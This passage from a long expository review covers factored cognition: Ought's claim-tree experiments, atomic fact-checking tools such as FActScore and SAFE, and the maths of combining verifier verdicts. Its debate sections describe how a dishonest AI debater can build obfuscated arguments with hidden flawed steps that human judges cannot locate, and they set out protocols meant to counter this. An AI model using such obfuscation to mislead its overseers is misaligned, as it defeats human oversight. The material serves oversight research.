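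The reading limit is harder to classify. A test of the factored cognition hypothesis needs some limit, but 200 characters of quotations is an arbitrary one, and raising it to 300 would fix some cases. Evidence spread over a text doesn't by itself refute the hypothesis, because a larger tree could collect it. One branch could establish that the medic is a former aid worker, another that a member acts as den mother, and a step above them could conclude that these people are adults. Building such a tree requires someone who has read the text and knows which details matter. Under the weakest-link rule, each added step is also another chance to lose a true claim.

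Under any setup, someone has to judge whether the subclaims add up to the main claim, and each further split of the argument adds another such judgment. The example from China shows that people can get this judgment wrong even when the subclaims are short and the whole step fits into a few hundred characters.

Judges did poorly even when the argument was not divided. At depth 1, each judge saw the complete argument, with the main claim and all the quotations on both sides, and accuracy was still only 0.65. Spreading a longer argument over several judges at depth 2 did not clearly raise or lower accuracy. Most of the difficulty was therefore already present when people had to judge a film review from a few short quotations, which makes it doubtful that dividing the argument caused the poor results. To measure the effect of dividing it, Ought would have needed some people to read an entire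 depth-2 tree and, ideally, others to read the entire review.

Judges also gave very different estimates for the same step with the same evidence, so division alone does not explain their disagreement. Ought suspected that the task was not clear enough and suggested starting with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic. If so, part of the problem was the workers and their instructions, because people with no shared standard for "likely" will give scattered percentages however well the argument is divided.

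The judges could not search the review, but they had help from an expert who had read all of it and was looking for the passages most damaging to the claim. A search engine does not usually offer that. The expert could pass on only 200 characters, though, so the experiment doesn't show what judges would have done if they could have looked things up themselves.

Several features of the study probably made the method look better than it was. Ought's own employees, who knew the study's purpose, wrote the main claims and were told to pick ones that a depth-2 tree would support well. The claims also stayed close to the text. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree and may have picked up context they were not supposed to have, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments when people reported it. Ought therefore did not think its results applied to a broad range of claims.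 It was somewhat reassured by the mixed performance, which suggested that it had not chosen an unusually convenient set. The mixed performance can also be read less favourably, since judges still rejected more than half of the true claims at the best depth-2 setting Ought found.

### The missing sequel

Ought called the study exploratory. In later work, it wanted to show that accuracy rises with depth, and it expected a tree of depth 5 to reliably settle more claims than one of depth 2. It eventually hoped to evaluate claims about whole collections of books, with judges spot-checking the arguments of experts in fields the judges know nothing about.

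Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. About three years later Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in debates about AI alignment, asked in a comment whether this was the final update. He did not find the experiments very conclusive, could not find anything more recent, and wanted to know what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition. His was the only comment on the post, and nobody had replied by September 2025.

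In an October 2020 post about its new forecasting software, Ought (2020) mentioned that it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019. The experiments therefore ended before the report on claim trees came out, and the programme tested none of the proposed improvements. The post gives no reason for ending the experiments, so it would be wrong to treat that decision as a judgment on the method.

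The software, called Elicit, later became an assistant for reading research papers, and Ought described it as an implementation of factored cognition. In 2022 Ought gave the example of checking whether a medical study was double-blind, with neither the participants nor the researchers knowing who received the treatment. The system might split this into whether each group was blinded, then into whether there was a placebo, and finally into whether a given paragraph states that there was one. A model can answer that last question by reading one paragraph, but Ought's judges could seldom answer their questions about film reviews that way.

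## How atomic fact-checking works and how well it matches human annotators

Atomic fact-checking tries to turn a whole text into questions as simple as whether a medical study used a placebo. Min and colleagues described the procedure for biographies in 2023, calling it FActScore, and later tools have kept its main steps.

### From a sentence to a score

Suppose somebody asks a language model for a biography of the singer and actress Ylona Garcia. In an example from Min and colleagues, one sentence of the result states that she has appeared in various television shows and names three of them. FActScore first cuts the biography into sentences. A language model then rewrites each sentence as a list of atomic facts, guided by instructions and a few finished examples. Stopping at sentences would be too coarse, because 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote mixed supported and unsupported information.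 The sentence about Garcia becomes eight facts, which human annotators labelled after looking them up in Wikipedia:

| Atomic fact | Label |
|---|---|
| Garcia appeared on several television programmes | Supported |
| She appeared on *ASAP* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is short for *All-Star Sunday Afternoon Party* | Supported |
| *ASAP* is a television programme | Supported |
| She appeared on *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* | Not supported |
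| *Wansapanataym Presents: Annika PINTAsera* is a television programme | Irrelevant |
| She appeared on *Maalaala Mo Kaya* | Not supported |
| *Maalaala Mo Kaya* is a television programme | Irrelevant |

A fact is "not supported" if Wikipedia contradicts it or has no evidence for it. A fact is irrelevant if it has nothing to do with the person, or if it only adds detail to an earlier unsupported fact. *Maalaala Mo Kaya* may well be a TV show, but that is irrelevant to Garcia unless she was in it. Irrelevant facts lower the score, so this sentence scores four out of eight, or 50%.

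In the automated version, software also looks up and labels each fact. Each fact should first make sense by itself, and "she appeared on *ASAP*" does not, because "she" could be anyone. FActScore can still check such facts because each biography has one subject. It searches only that person's Wikipedia page and adds their name to the search query, as Lage and Ostermann (2025) explain in *OpenFActScore*.

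Texts on other topics need a separate rewriting step. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an answer about Canada that contains the statement "It does not have a king". Nobody can check this until "Canada" replaces "it". A later claim in the same answer, that Elizabeth II is also queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms, is harder to rewrite because "other" refers back to Canada. The new version has to mention either 16 realms including Canada or 15 realms besides Canada.

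FActScore splits the Wikipedia page into passages of up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and retrieves the five that best match the fact. The verifier receives these passages, the fact and the question "True or False?". If the software can read the model's probabilities for the two answers, it picks the more likely one. Otherwise, it looks for either word in the model's reply.

The verifier sometimes relies on its own assumptions instead of the retrieved passages. It labeled the statement that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian as true, apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. One version of FActScore therefore adds a second test. It hides each word of the fact in turn, uses a different kind of model to estimate how likely that word is given the retrieved text, and averages the results. A fact counts as supported only if it passes both tests, and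 the second test correctly rejected the statement about Oboh.

The last step combines the verdicts. If *y* is a text, *A* is the list of atomic facts in it and *C* is the source, the text's score is

*f*(*y*) = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*).

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over all the requests it answers. The average excludes requests the model declines, which can favour a cautious model. The score doesn't penalise omissions either. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is largely correct but never explains how she got back into the line of succession and became queen.

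### The assumptions behind the score

The formula gives a meaningful number only under three assumptions:

1. Nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given fact.
2. Every fact is equally important.
3. The source does not contradict itself.

Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because biographies mostly contain specific, objective statements, and Wikipedia covers people well and is fairly consistent. Biographies also allowed a varied sample of 183 people, who came from four world regions and ranged from famous to very obscure, though all had Wikipedia pages. Ought, by contrast, had chosen open-ended questions.

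The third assumption mostly holds. One exception is the Wikipedia page on the Australian politician Tim Fischer, where the text gave 2009 as the year he became ambassador to the Holy See and a table gave 2008. Wikipedia is also incomplete. When Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 facts about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support, they found that three were true. One was the title of a memoir, which they found on Google Books.

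The assumption of equal importance is the least realistic, as Garcia's sentence shows. Two of its four supported facts are about *ASAP* itself, namely what the letters stand for and that it is a TV show. If the list contained only her appearances in the three named shows, the score would fall from 50% to 33%, even though the text and the verdicts would be the same. A text's score therefore depends partly on how finely the splitter divides it into facts.

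### People can do this task too

Min and colleagues had people do the whole task before they automated it. They collected biographies from OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and from PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. One group of freelancers split the texts into facts, starting from splits proposed by InstructGPT. Another group, with fact-checking experience, labelled the facts. Everyone first had to pass a two-hour test. The texts averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the system, and each cost about $4 to annotate.

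Two people independently labelled a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of the facts for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Most of PerplexityAI's facts were supported, so some agreement would arise by chance, but two people assigning the three labels at random in the same proportions would agree only about 55% of the time.

In Ought's experiments, judges gave widely scattered estimates for the same step. But people can judge small pieces consistently, at least when the pieces are facts about a person's life and the judges are tested professionals. This counts against the idea that Ought's experiments struggled simply because people are bad at judging small pieces.

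However, these annotators worked under much easier conditions than Ought's judges. In each assignment, one annotator judged about 100 facts from three biographies of the same person, one from each system, and could keep the same Wikipedia page open throughout. If the $4 per text went entirely on wages of $15 to $25 an hour, each fact took 17 to 28 seconds, less than a third of the 90 seconds that had left Mosaic's participants frantic. Annotators could work this quickly because they did not have to learn a new context for every fact. They divided the text into separate judgments, but nobody restricted what they could see, so their agreement does not test the factored cognition hypothesis.

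Min and colleagues traced about 70% of the disagreements they examined to facts whose support was debatable, and another 21% to plain mistakes. One biography called Gerhard Fischer an inventor, as does the title of his Wikipedia page, but he commercialised the metal detector and did not invent it. In another case, annotators had to decide whether the actor Chadwick Boseman "became an African American pioneer".

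Judgments like these resemble the claims about film reviews that Ought gave its judges, but they are rare in biographies. Annotators disagreed on about 9% of the facts overall, so if the examined cases are typical, debatable facts caused disagreement on only about 6% of all facts.

Many verdicts also need very little reading. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from PerplexityAI's biographies. In 13 cases, a single Wikipedia sentence contradicted the fact, for example by giving a different year. In another seven, an annotator had to read the whole page, usually because it left out something it should have mentioned if the fact were true. One biography listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but neither her page nor the film's page connects the two.

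Ought's judges often overlooked this kind of missing evidence. Fact-checkers follow the rule that a fact without evidence is not supported. They can also see the gap more easily than they could in a claim tree, because they have only one statement to check.

Outside biographies, finding the evidence takes people much longer. Wang and colleagues annotated 94 ChatGPT answers on all kinds of subjects, most of them chosen because they were likely to contain errors. Working by hand, an annotator needed about an hour and a half for a 120-word answer and more than four hours for a 400-word one. A tool that suggested splits and evidence cut the time for a shorter answer to between 15 and 30 minutes. The evidence it found settled 439 of the 661 claims worth checking. Annotators had to search further for the other 222 and still could not decide 30 of them.

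People can still agree fairly well when they have to search the web. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), three annotators with full internet access judged each fact independently. Their agreement was 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

### Why splitting is easy to automate

In fact-checking, the writer has already stated all the parts, so the splitter only has to separate them. For example, it is nearly obvious where to split a sentence that names three television shows. Mosaic's participants, by contrast, had to invent their subquestions, and Ought's experts had to construct their claim trees.

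Wang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's splits with the final versions approved by their annotators. Of 277 checkable sentences, 211 had the same number of claims in both. ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 sentences and fewer for 18. Where the numbers matched, the wording was also very close, with a word overlap of 0.88. The comparison shows that the annotators rarely found much to correct, but it probably overstates the agreement, because they edited ChatGPT's splits instead of starting from the bare text, and people tend to leave an acceptable suggestion alone.

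The people who revised InstructGPT's splits for FActScore made more changes, dividing facts further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%, according to Min and colleagues. Much of this may be a matter of taste. Wang and colleagues call the notion of an atomic claim subjective, and say that a sentence stating that Canada is a constitutional monarchy and so does not have a king can count as one claim or two.

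By 2026 even small models could split sentences into separate claims. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, tested three openly available models with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters, and added a program to check and repair the results. The program uses grammatical analysis to find claims that still contain two statements, checks that no name, date or number has disappeared, and removes near-duplicates. In one example, a model writes that "he" received the Nobel Prize in 1921, and the program restores Albert Einstein's name. With these repairs, a model with 8 billion parameters matched or beat Google's larger Gemini Flash on a test built from Wikipedia sentences. News sentences were harder, and in the worst case the models' unrepaired splits kept only about 82% of the names and figures.

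Splitting can still lose information about how claims relate to each other. Wang and colleagues point out that their method cannot tell whether the steps of a recipe are in the wrong order, since each step may be correct by itself.

Their tests also suggest that judging claims is much harder than splitting text into them. They scored various verifiers by F1, which combines the share of false claims a verifier catches with the share of the claims it calls false that are actually false. A perfect score is 1. The best verifier, which used GPT-4 and Google search, scored 0.63. It caught 80% of the false claims, but nearly half of the claims it called false were true. Calling every claim false would have scored 0.33. The answers were unusually difficult, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But the models could already split text well in 2023, and most of the remaining errors came from finding and weighing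 evidence.

### SAFE and its successors

FActScore depends on each text having a known subject with a Wikipedia page. In 2024 Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which searches the web instead and so can check answers on many more subjects. It makes five Google queries for each fact. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) describes a checker built on the same plan. A model splits the answer into facts and rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone. For each fact, it then writes a search query, reads the results, and may write another query based on them. Finally, it judges whether the collected passages support the fact.

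SAFE also came with a score that rewards longer answers, to stop a model from doing well by stating one thing it is sure of. In the form Huang and Chen give, *P* is the share of statements that are supported, *n* is the number of statements and *K* is the number a reader is assumed to want. The score is

F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *R* = min(1, *n*/*K*).

With *K* = 100, an answer with 40 statements, 36 of them supported, has *P* = 0.9 and *R* = 0.4 and scores 0.55. An answer with one true statement and nothing else scores 0.02. The formula counts statements regardless of their importance, so a long biography of Mary I could leave out how she became queen and still score well.

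Web search mattered less than one might expect. When Huang and Chen replaced Google with a collection of Wikipedia passages, the number of supported facts per answer still correlated with SAFE's at 0.93. The correlation for unsupported facts was 0.82, so the choice of source affected that count more.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* introduces a checker called BAFE, which makes one query per fact and searches Wikipedia, using Google only as a fallback. SAFE agreed with the majority of the human annotators on about 84% of facts. BAFE did better, and it ran four times faster at less than a seventh of the cost. The paper attributes this to Google's short snippets, which often lack context, and to SAFE's five queries, which return many duplicates and distracting results. The comparison comes from BAFE's own developers, but it suggests that a coherent passage helps a verifier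 more than a larger number of fragments does. Ought's judges had faced a similar problem with short quotations.

Lage and Ostermann replaced the commercial models in the original method with two openly available ones, using Olmo to split the text and Gemma to judge the facts. Their scores for ten language models correlated with the original FActScores at 0.99 but were much lower. GPT-4 received 50%, compared with 73% and 60% from the two original versions. FActScores therefore work well for comparing models checked with the same tool, but they are a poor guide to the absolute share of true statements unless someone has compared the tool with human labels.

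Automated checking also made it practical to use the verdicts in training, as Ought had hoped to do with human judgments. Huang and Chen's system labeled a sentence good only if every fact in it was supported, and a whole answer good if its F1@100 was above 0.75. Models trained on these labels became more accurate and more helpful.

### How OpenAI reports factual errors

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Based on human labels, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Having people check the 6,500 biographies in Min and colleagues' larger comparison would have cost $26,000. Automated estimates made that unnecessary, and the best came within two percentage points of the human scores.

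Some AI companies have since used the method in their system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the share of false claims in answers to questions from FActScore and from LongFact, a collection of prompts that ask for detailed answers about things, people and concepts. OpenAI's o3 model first lists all of an answer's factual claims that are relevant to the question. Other copies of o3 then check the claims in batches of ten, searching the web and marking each one true, false or unsure. By this measure, GPT-5's reasoning version made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3.

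Each copy of o3 also receives the original question and the complete answer, so it can tell who "she" refers to in a claim, and nobody has to rewrite the claims to stand alone. This departs from the original idea of factored cognition because each worker can see the whole text, even though the work is divided. The list of claims mainly keeps the verifier from overlooking anything.

For ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI used a different grader, also with web access, and asked people to judge the claims the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time, less often than the annotators of the 2023 biographies had agreed with each other. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. OpenAI was evaluating its own grader, but if this finding is right, agreement with human annotators was no longer a good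 measure of such a grader's accuracy.

A chart from the same tests, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows that 4.5% of claims by GPT-5's reasoning version were wrong, compared with 12.7% for o3. The share of answers with at least one major error was 4.8% for GPT-5's reasoning version and 22.0% for o3. These figures are not comparable with the 2023 FActScores because the questions, sources and graders were all different.

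OpenAI's 2026 cards were less consistent in their choice of measure. In July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It gave the share of new answers that contained any error and the share that repeated the reported error. The August update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), again counted both wrong claims and answers with at least one error, using three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy conversations, conversations with reported errors, and medical, legal and financial questions. On all three, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol had error rates roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced.

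OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the more capable model that followed in September, again uses the two measures from July in its section on factual errors. Both measures apply to whole answers. Under the first, an answer with one false statement fails no matter how many true statements it contains, whereas FActScore would deduct only a few points.

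## How the rule for combining verdicts changes the result

The rule for combining verdicts determines how much the verifier's mistakes affect the result. A verifier that gets about one verdict in eight wrong can estimate a model's accuracy almost exactly when its verdicts are averaged, yet reject nearly every sound 30-step argument when every step must pass.

### How errors cancel in an average

Suppose a source supports a share *p* of the facts in some texts. The verifier passes an unsupported fact with probability *a* and fails a supported one with probability *b*. Its expected score is made up of the supported facts it passes and the unsupported facts it wrongly passes:

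*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

Subtracting the true share *p* gives the expected score error:

(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*.

For example, if *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.10, the verifier wrongly passes 6% of all facts and wrongly fails another 6%. So 12% of its verdicts are wrong, but its expected score is exactly 60%.

The errors cancel here only because *a*/*b* happens to equal *p*/(1 − *p*). The same verifier would give an expected score of 30% to texts whose true score is 20%, and 82.5% to texts whose true score is 90%. It moves scores towards the middle but keeps them in the right order, provided its error rates are the same for all texts. A checker can therefore rank models well and still misstate their absolute scores, as the version of FActScore built on open models did.

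Averaging also reduces random error. If the errors in this example are independent, chance will typically shift the score by about six points for a single biography with 35 facts, but by only half a point over the roughly 5,400 facts in ChatGPT's biographies.

### The cancellation in FActScore's data

Min and colleagues measured the score error and how well each verifier judged single facts. For single facts they used F1, given here out of 100 instead of 1. The small model they tested had 7 billion parameters. The second test hides each word in turn.

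| Verifier | ChatGPT's texts: score error | ChatGPT's texts: F1 | PerplexityAI's texts: score error | PerplexityAI's texts: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.3 | 45.0 | 21.5 | 25.7 |
| Small model with retrieval | 17.1 | 61.9 | 0.1 | 51.1 |
| Small model with retrieval and second test | 0.4 | 70.5 | 9.9 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 6.8 | 80.2 | 0.8 | 65.8 |

ChatGPT was the best judge of single facts in both sets of texts. On its own texts, however, its estimate of the score was off by 6.8 points, hardly better than random guessing, while the estimate from the small model with the second test was off by only 0.4.

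The published figures allow a rough estimate of each model's errors. The small model wrongly passed about 12% of the facts and wrongly failed about 12%, so nearly a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. ChatGPT got only about 15% of the facts wrong, but 11% were unsupported facts that it passed and 4% were supported facts that it failed. Min and colleagues also explain the result by noting that most of ChatGPT's mistakes went in one direction, while the small model's did not.

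The order was reversed on PerplexityAI's texts. More of their facts were supported, so a verifier had fewer chances to wrongly pass a fact and more chances to wrongly fail one. The second test makes the small model stricter, which removed a 17-point overestimate on ChatGPT's texts but caused a 9.9-point underestimate on PerplexityAI's. A verifier with an F1 of only 51.1 had the smallest score error in the table, 0.1.

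No single verifier achieved the reported error of less than two points on all three systems, and Min and colleagues needed human labels to see which was best for each. They advise anyone who scores a new model to run two versions and report how well the two agree. When they tried the method on ChatGPT's summaries of ten research papers, its score was 7.4 points too high.

Even Ought's judges do fairly well by this measure. Of the 49 claims, 24 were true, and the judges accepted 21 with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. Their score was off by about six points, although 43% of their verdicts were wrong. Deciding by coin toss would have come closer on average, because about half the claims were true.

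### How errors accumulate along an argument

If each sound step passes with probability *s* and the errors are independent, the weakest-link rule accepts a sound argument of *k* steps with probability *s*ᵏ. When *s* is 0.88, the verifier is again wrong 12% of the time, and a sound four-step argument, about the size of Ought's claim trees, passes 60% of the time. A sound argument with 30 steps, about as many as there are facts in a biography, passes 2% of the time. To accept 90% of sound 30-step arguments, the verifier could reject only about one sound step in 285.

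The rule does keep out false conclusions. Suppose an argument has one unsound step, which the verifier passes with probability 0.15. With four steps the argument passes about 10% of the time, and with 30 steps about 0.4%. At either length, a sound argument is about six times as likely to pass as one with a single bad step. Passing is therefore equally strong evidence of soundness for long and short arguments, but long arguments rarely pass.

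Ought's best setting accepted 10 of 24 true claims. Judges who independently passed sound steps 81% of the time would produce about the same result, so the low acceptance rate for whole claims doesn't imply that the judges were very poor at evaluating single steps.

Real errors are rarely independent, and Ought had several judges for each step. The following illustrative calculations all assume that a judge passes 88% of sound steps on average:

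| How the steps are judged | Sound 4-step arguments accepted | Sound 30-step arguments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge per step, independent errors | 60% | 2% |
| One judge per step, errors concentrated in a fifth of the arguments | 75% | 44% |
| Majority of three independent judges | 85% | 30% |
| Majority of five independent judges | 94% | 65% |
| Five independent judges, any of whom can reject the step | 8% | Almost none |

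In the second row, judges pass 98% of the sound steps in most arguments but only 48% in the difficult fifth of arguments. Clustering the errors this way helps under the weakest-link rule, because many of the mistakes fall on arguments that have already failed, but it doesn't help an average, because it makes the score vary more by chance. The last row resembles Ought's use of the 1st percentile, although Ought's judges could reject a step only by giving a very low estimate.

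The rule matters less when a verifier only has to compare candidates. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), a larger verifier scored a small mathematics model's reasoning step by step. Multiplying the step scores, averaging them or taking the lowest gave comparable results. Low scores for all long chains do no harm if the best chain still ranks first, but they are a problem for a system that has to decide whether to trust a single chain.

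*Position* (2026), a paper on how to report evaluation results, treats the weakest-link rule as the cautious end of a range of rules that includes averaging. It applies the weakest-link rule where one component depends on another, and argues that evaluators should state and calibrate their choice of rule instead of averaging by default. An average describes biographical facts reasonably well because they mostly don't depend on one another the way the steps of an argument usually do.

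### Judges who make the same mistakes

The gains from extra judges in the table depend on each judge making different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with language models that chose the better of two responses. They describe *n* judges, whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, by an effective number:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

The main group had ten judges, made from five open models with two kinds of instructions each. The correlation between judges was 0.21, so the ten provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

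Better models still made correlated errors. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote of the three would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right 93.3% of the time. If sound steps passed at those rates, the weakest-link rule would accept about 58% of sound 30-step arguments at the independent rate and 12% at the observed rate. On a second set of questions, about the safety of responses, the majority vote did slightly worse than the average single model.

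*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between frontier judges from one company and those from several, so using judges from different companies may not help much.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

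A system also can't always detect shared errors by looking for contradictions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if two models share a mistake and each is consistent about it, there is no contradiction to find.

### Certifying a whole text

Atomic fact-checking works well for a developer comparing two models, who wants an average. But a reader who wants to know whether one particular biography is free of errors has to check that every statement in it is true. That calls for the weakest-link rule, under which wrong verdicts no longer cancel out.

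OpenAI's recent measure, the share of answers with any error, lies between these cases. It is an average over many answers, so wrongly failed and wrongly passed answers can still cancel. But a single false alarm is enough to fail an answer, so the risk of wrongly failing one grows with the number of claims it contains. If a grader wrongly flagged 1% of true claims, independently, it would fail about a third of flawless answers with 40 claims.

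*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) describes a way to certify whole answers by deleting the doubtful parts. The system splits an answer into subclaims, gives each a confidence score and removes those below a cutoff. It sets the cutoff using answers that people have already checked. Suppose there are 49 of these, and the goal is for 80% of answers to contain no error. For each checked answer, the system finds the most lenient cutoff that removes every false subclaim. It then sorts the 49 cutoffs from lenient to strict and uses the 40th. A new answer of the same kind has at least a 40 in 50 chance of needing a cutoff no stricter than that.

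About 30% of GPT-4's answers to FActScore prompts were entirely correct. Deleting doubtful subclaims raised this to 80%, and the answers kept most of their subclaims. The verifier's individual judgments did not have to be very reliable, because the system could drop any subclaims that were in doubt.

Stricter targets can cause this method to leave most answers empty. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applied it to GPT-4o-mini, by then an old and small model, on questions that require several searches. With a target of 95%, more than 96% of the answers contained no unsupported claim, but only about 10% contained any claims. Of the non-empty answers, 72% to 78% were fully supported.

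The guarantee also covers only answers that resemble the checked examples. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) warns that the guarantee can fail if users phrase their questions differently, developers change the model, or someone deliberately manipulates the input. Deletion works for a list of facts because the remaining facts are still true, but deleting a doubtful step from an argument may leave the conclusion without support.

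### Flaws that nobody can locate

The errors discussed so far were accidental, but *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when someone exploits the weakest-link rule deliberately. Barnes and Christiano had tested debate with human judges and debaters, mainly on physics questions such as how a melting iceberg behaves. In each round, the debaters broke a claim into smaller ones and pursued one of them. Barnes and Christiano hoped that an honest debater could lead the judge to the bad step in an argument far too large to read.

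Barnes and Christiano found what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build a large argument with only a few wrong steps, and neither side knew which ones they were. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, because there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater can prove with a standard test that RSA-2048 is not prime, so one of the two statements must be false. But anyone who could reliably tell which statement was false in every round could factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a practical amount of time.

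Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to fool a judge, who can learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. They worried more about the physics arguments, because honest arguments looked much the same. Two honest arguments that they had expanded less than halfway already contained around 30 claims each. The debaters' largest disagreement about any of the smallest claims was between almost 100% and 96%. A judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Ought's judges were far less precise than that, with estimates for a single step that could differ by tens of percentage points.

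Random checks don't help much either. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is wrong and a judge checks ten at random, the judge has a 1% chance of finding the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough for such a search to find a single flaw, or if it stays correct unless it has many flaws. This also undermines Ought's Most Interesting Branch, because an honest expert can't choose the decisive branch if the flaw is too hard to find.

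The problem also bears on the factored cognition hypothesis. Long experience may give an expert good reason to be 90% sure of an answer, even if the expert can't write out an argument in which a layperson can verify every step. Any argument made for the layperson may be so unlike the expert's own reasoning that the expert can't spot the errors in it.

### A debate that does not require finding the flaw

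In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proposed new rules in which one AI system, the prover, answers a question and splits its answer into subclaims. Another, the estimator, states how likely the subclaims are to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate for it is too high or too low, and splits it further. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last small claim. Earlier rounds are judged by comparing the estimator's previous probability with the one its new probabilities imply. The prover earns a reward if it was right about whether the estimate was too high or too low.

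Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true while rejecting the claim that all ten are true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only ten points and the prover gains little. An honest estimator can therefore defeat the argument without finding the false subclaim.

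Honest provers win under two main assumptions, that they can answer every subquestion in their own arguments and that those arguments are stable. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim's verdict changes with probability at most *ε*, the conclusion changes with probability at most *ρε*, where *ρ* is fairly small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4.

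Without stability, the estimator can still defeat false arguments, but it will also defeat true ones that depend on every detail. As with the weakest-link rule, this safety means some correct answers fail. The original proof's definition of stability was wrong, and a revised version from July 2026 corrected it.

The guarantee holds on average over many questions. It also requires arguments with few subclaims per step, because the computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims. More importantly for a comparison with Ought, the theory assumes that the human's verdicts on the smallest claims are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors and experiments on real language models to future work.

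Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, replaced the average guarantee with one that holds for each question. Their version also shows why the rule for combining verdicts matters when someone is trying to hide a mistake. Suppose a debater claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and the majority decides. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be false, so an opponent who checks one at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one. If the debater claims support from only 50 papers, a single false claim is enough to change the outcome, and the opponent's chance may be one in 50. If the conclusion requires all 99 claims to be true, the chance may be one in 99.

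The same *ρ* as in prover-estimator debate measures this. It is 4 for the two-thirds majority and *n* for a weakest-link rule with *n* subclaims. In the new protocol, a debater whose argument has too high a *ρ* loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After *d* rounds, the opponent has at least a 1/*ρ*ᵈ chance of having caught a false answer. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, that is one in 64, so about 300 repetitions give a 99% chance of catching it. The full tree, with 99 subclaims at every step, would have 970,299 claims at the bottom.

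Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses only human verdicts and no information about how humans reach them. Better debating rules alone will therefore not solve the problem for long arguments in which every step is essential.

The right rule depends on the claim, so a developer can't just switch to a majority vote. The claim that a reviewer was glad about the spread of a film's political message fails if any part of it lacks support. The claim that a reviewer liked the film may rest on a dozen passages, and could still hold if a judge misread two of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that important problems fall into two groups. Some are exact, such as mathematical proofs, and a computer can check them. Others rest on a lot of noisy evidence, and their answers can be stable despite a few errors. Barnes and Christiano were less optimistic, and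 believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is small or robust enough.

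## What happens when search is removed or the model is changed

Factored question-answering experiments and atomic fact-checking differed in several ways at once, but Min and colleagues also ran tests that changed only one factor. In every test, verifiers judged facts from biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. In some runs the verifier was given five Wikipedia passages with each fact, and in others it could use only what it had learned in training. Min and colleagues also compared three models as verifiers. Human annotators had split the biographies into facts for every verifier, so differences in splitting could not affect the results.

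### The same facts with and without Wikipedia

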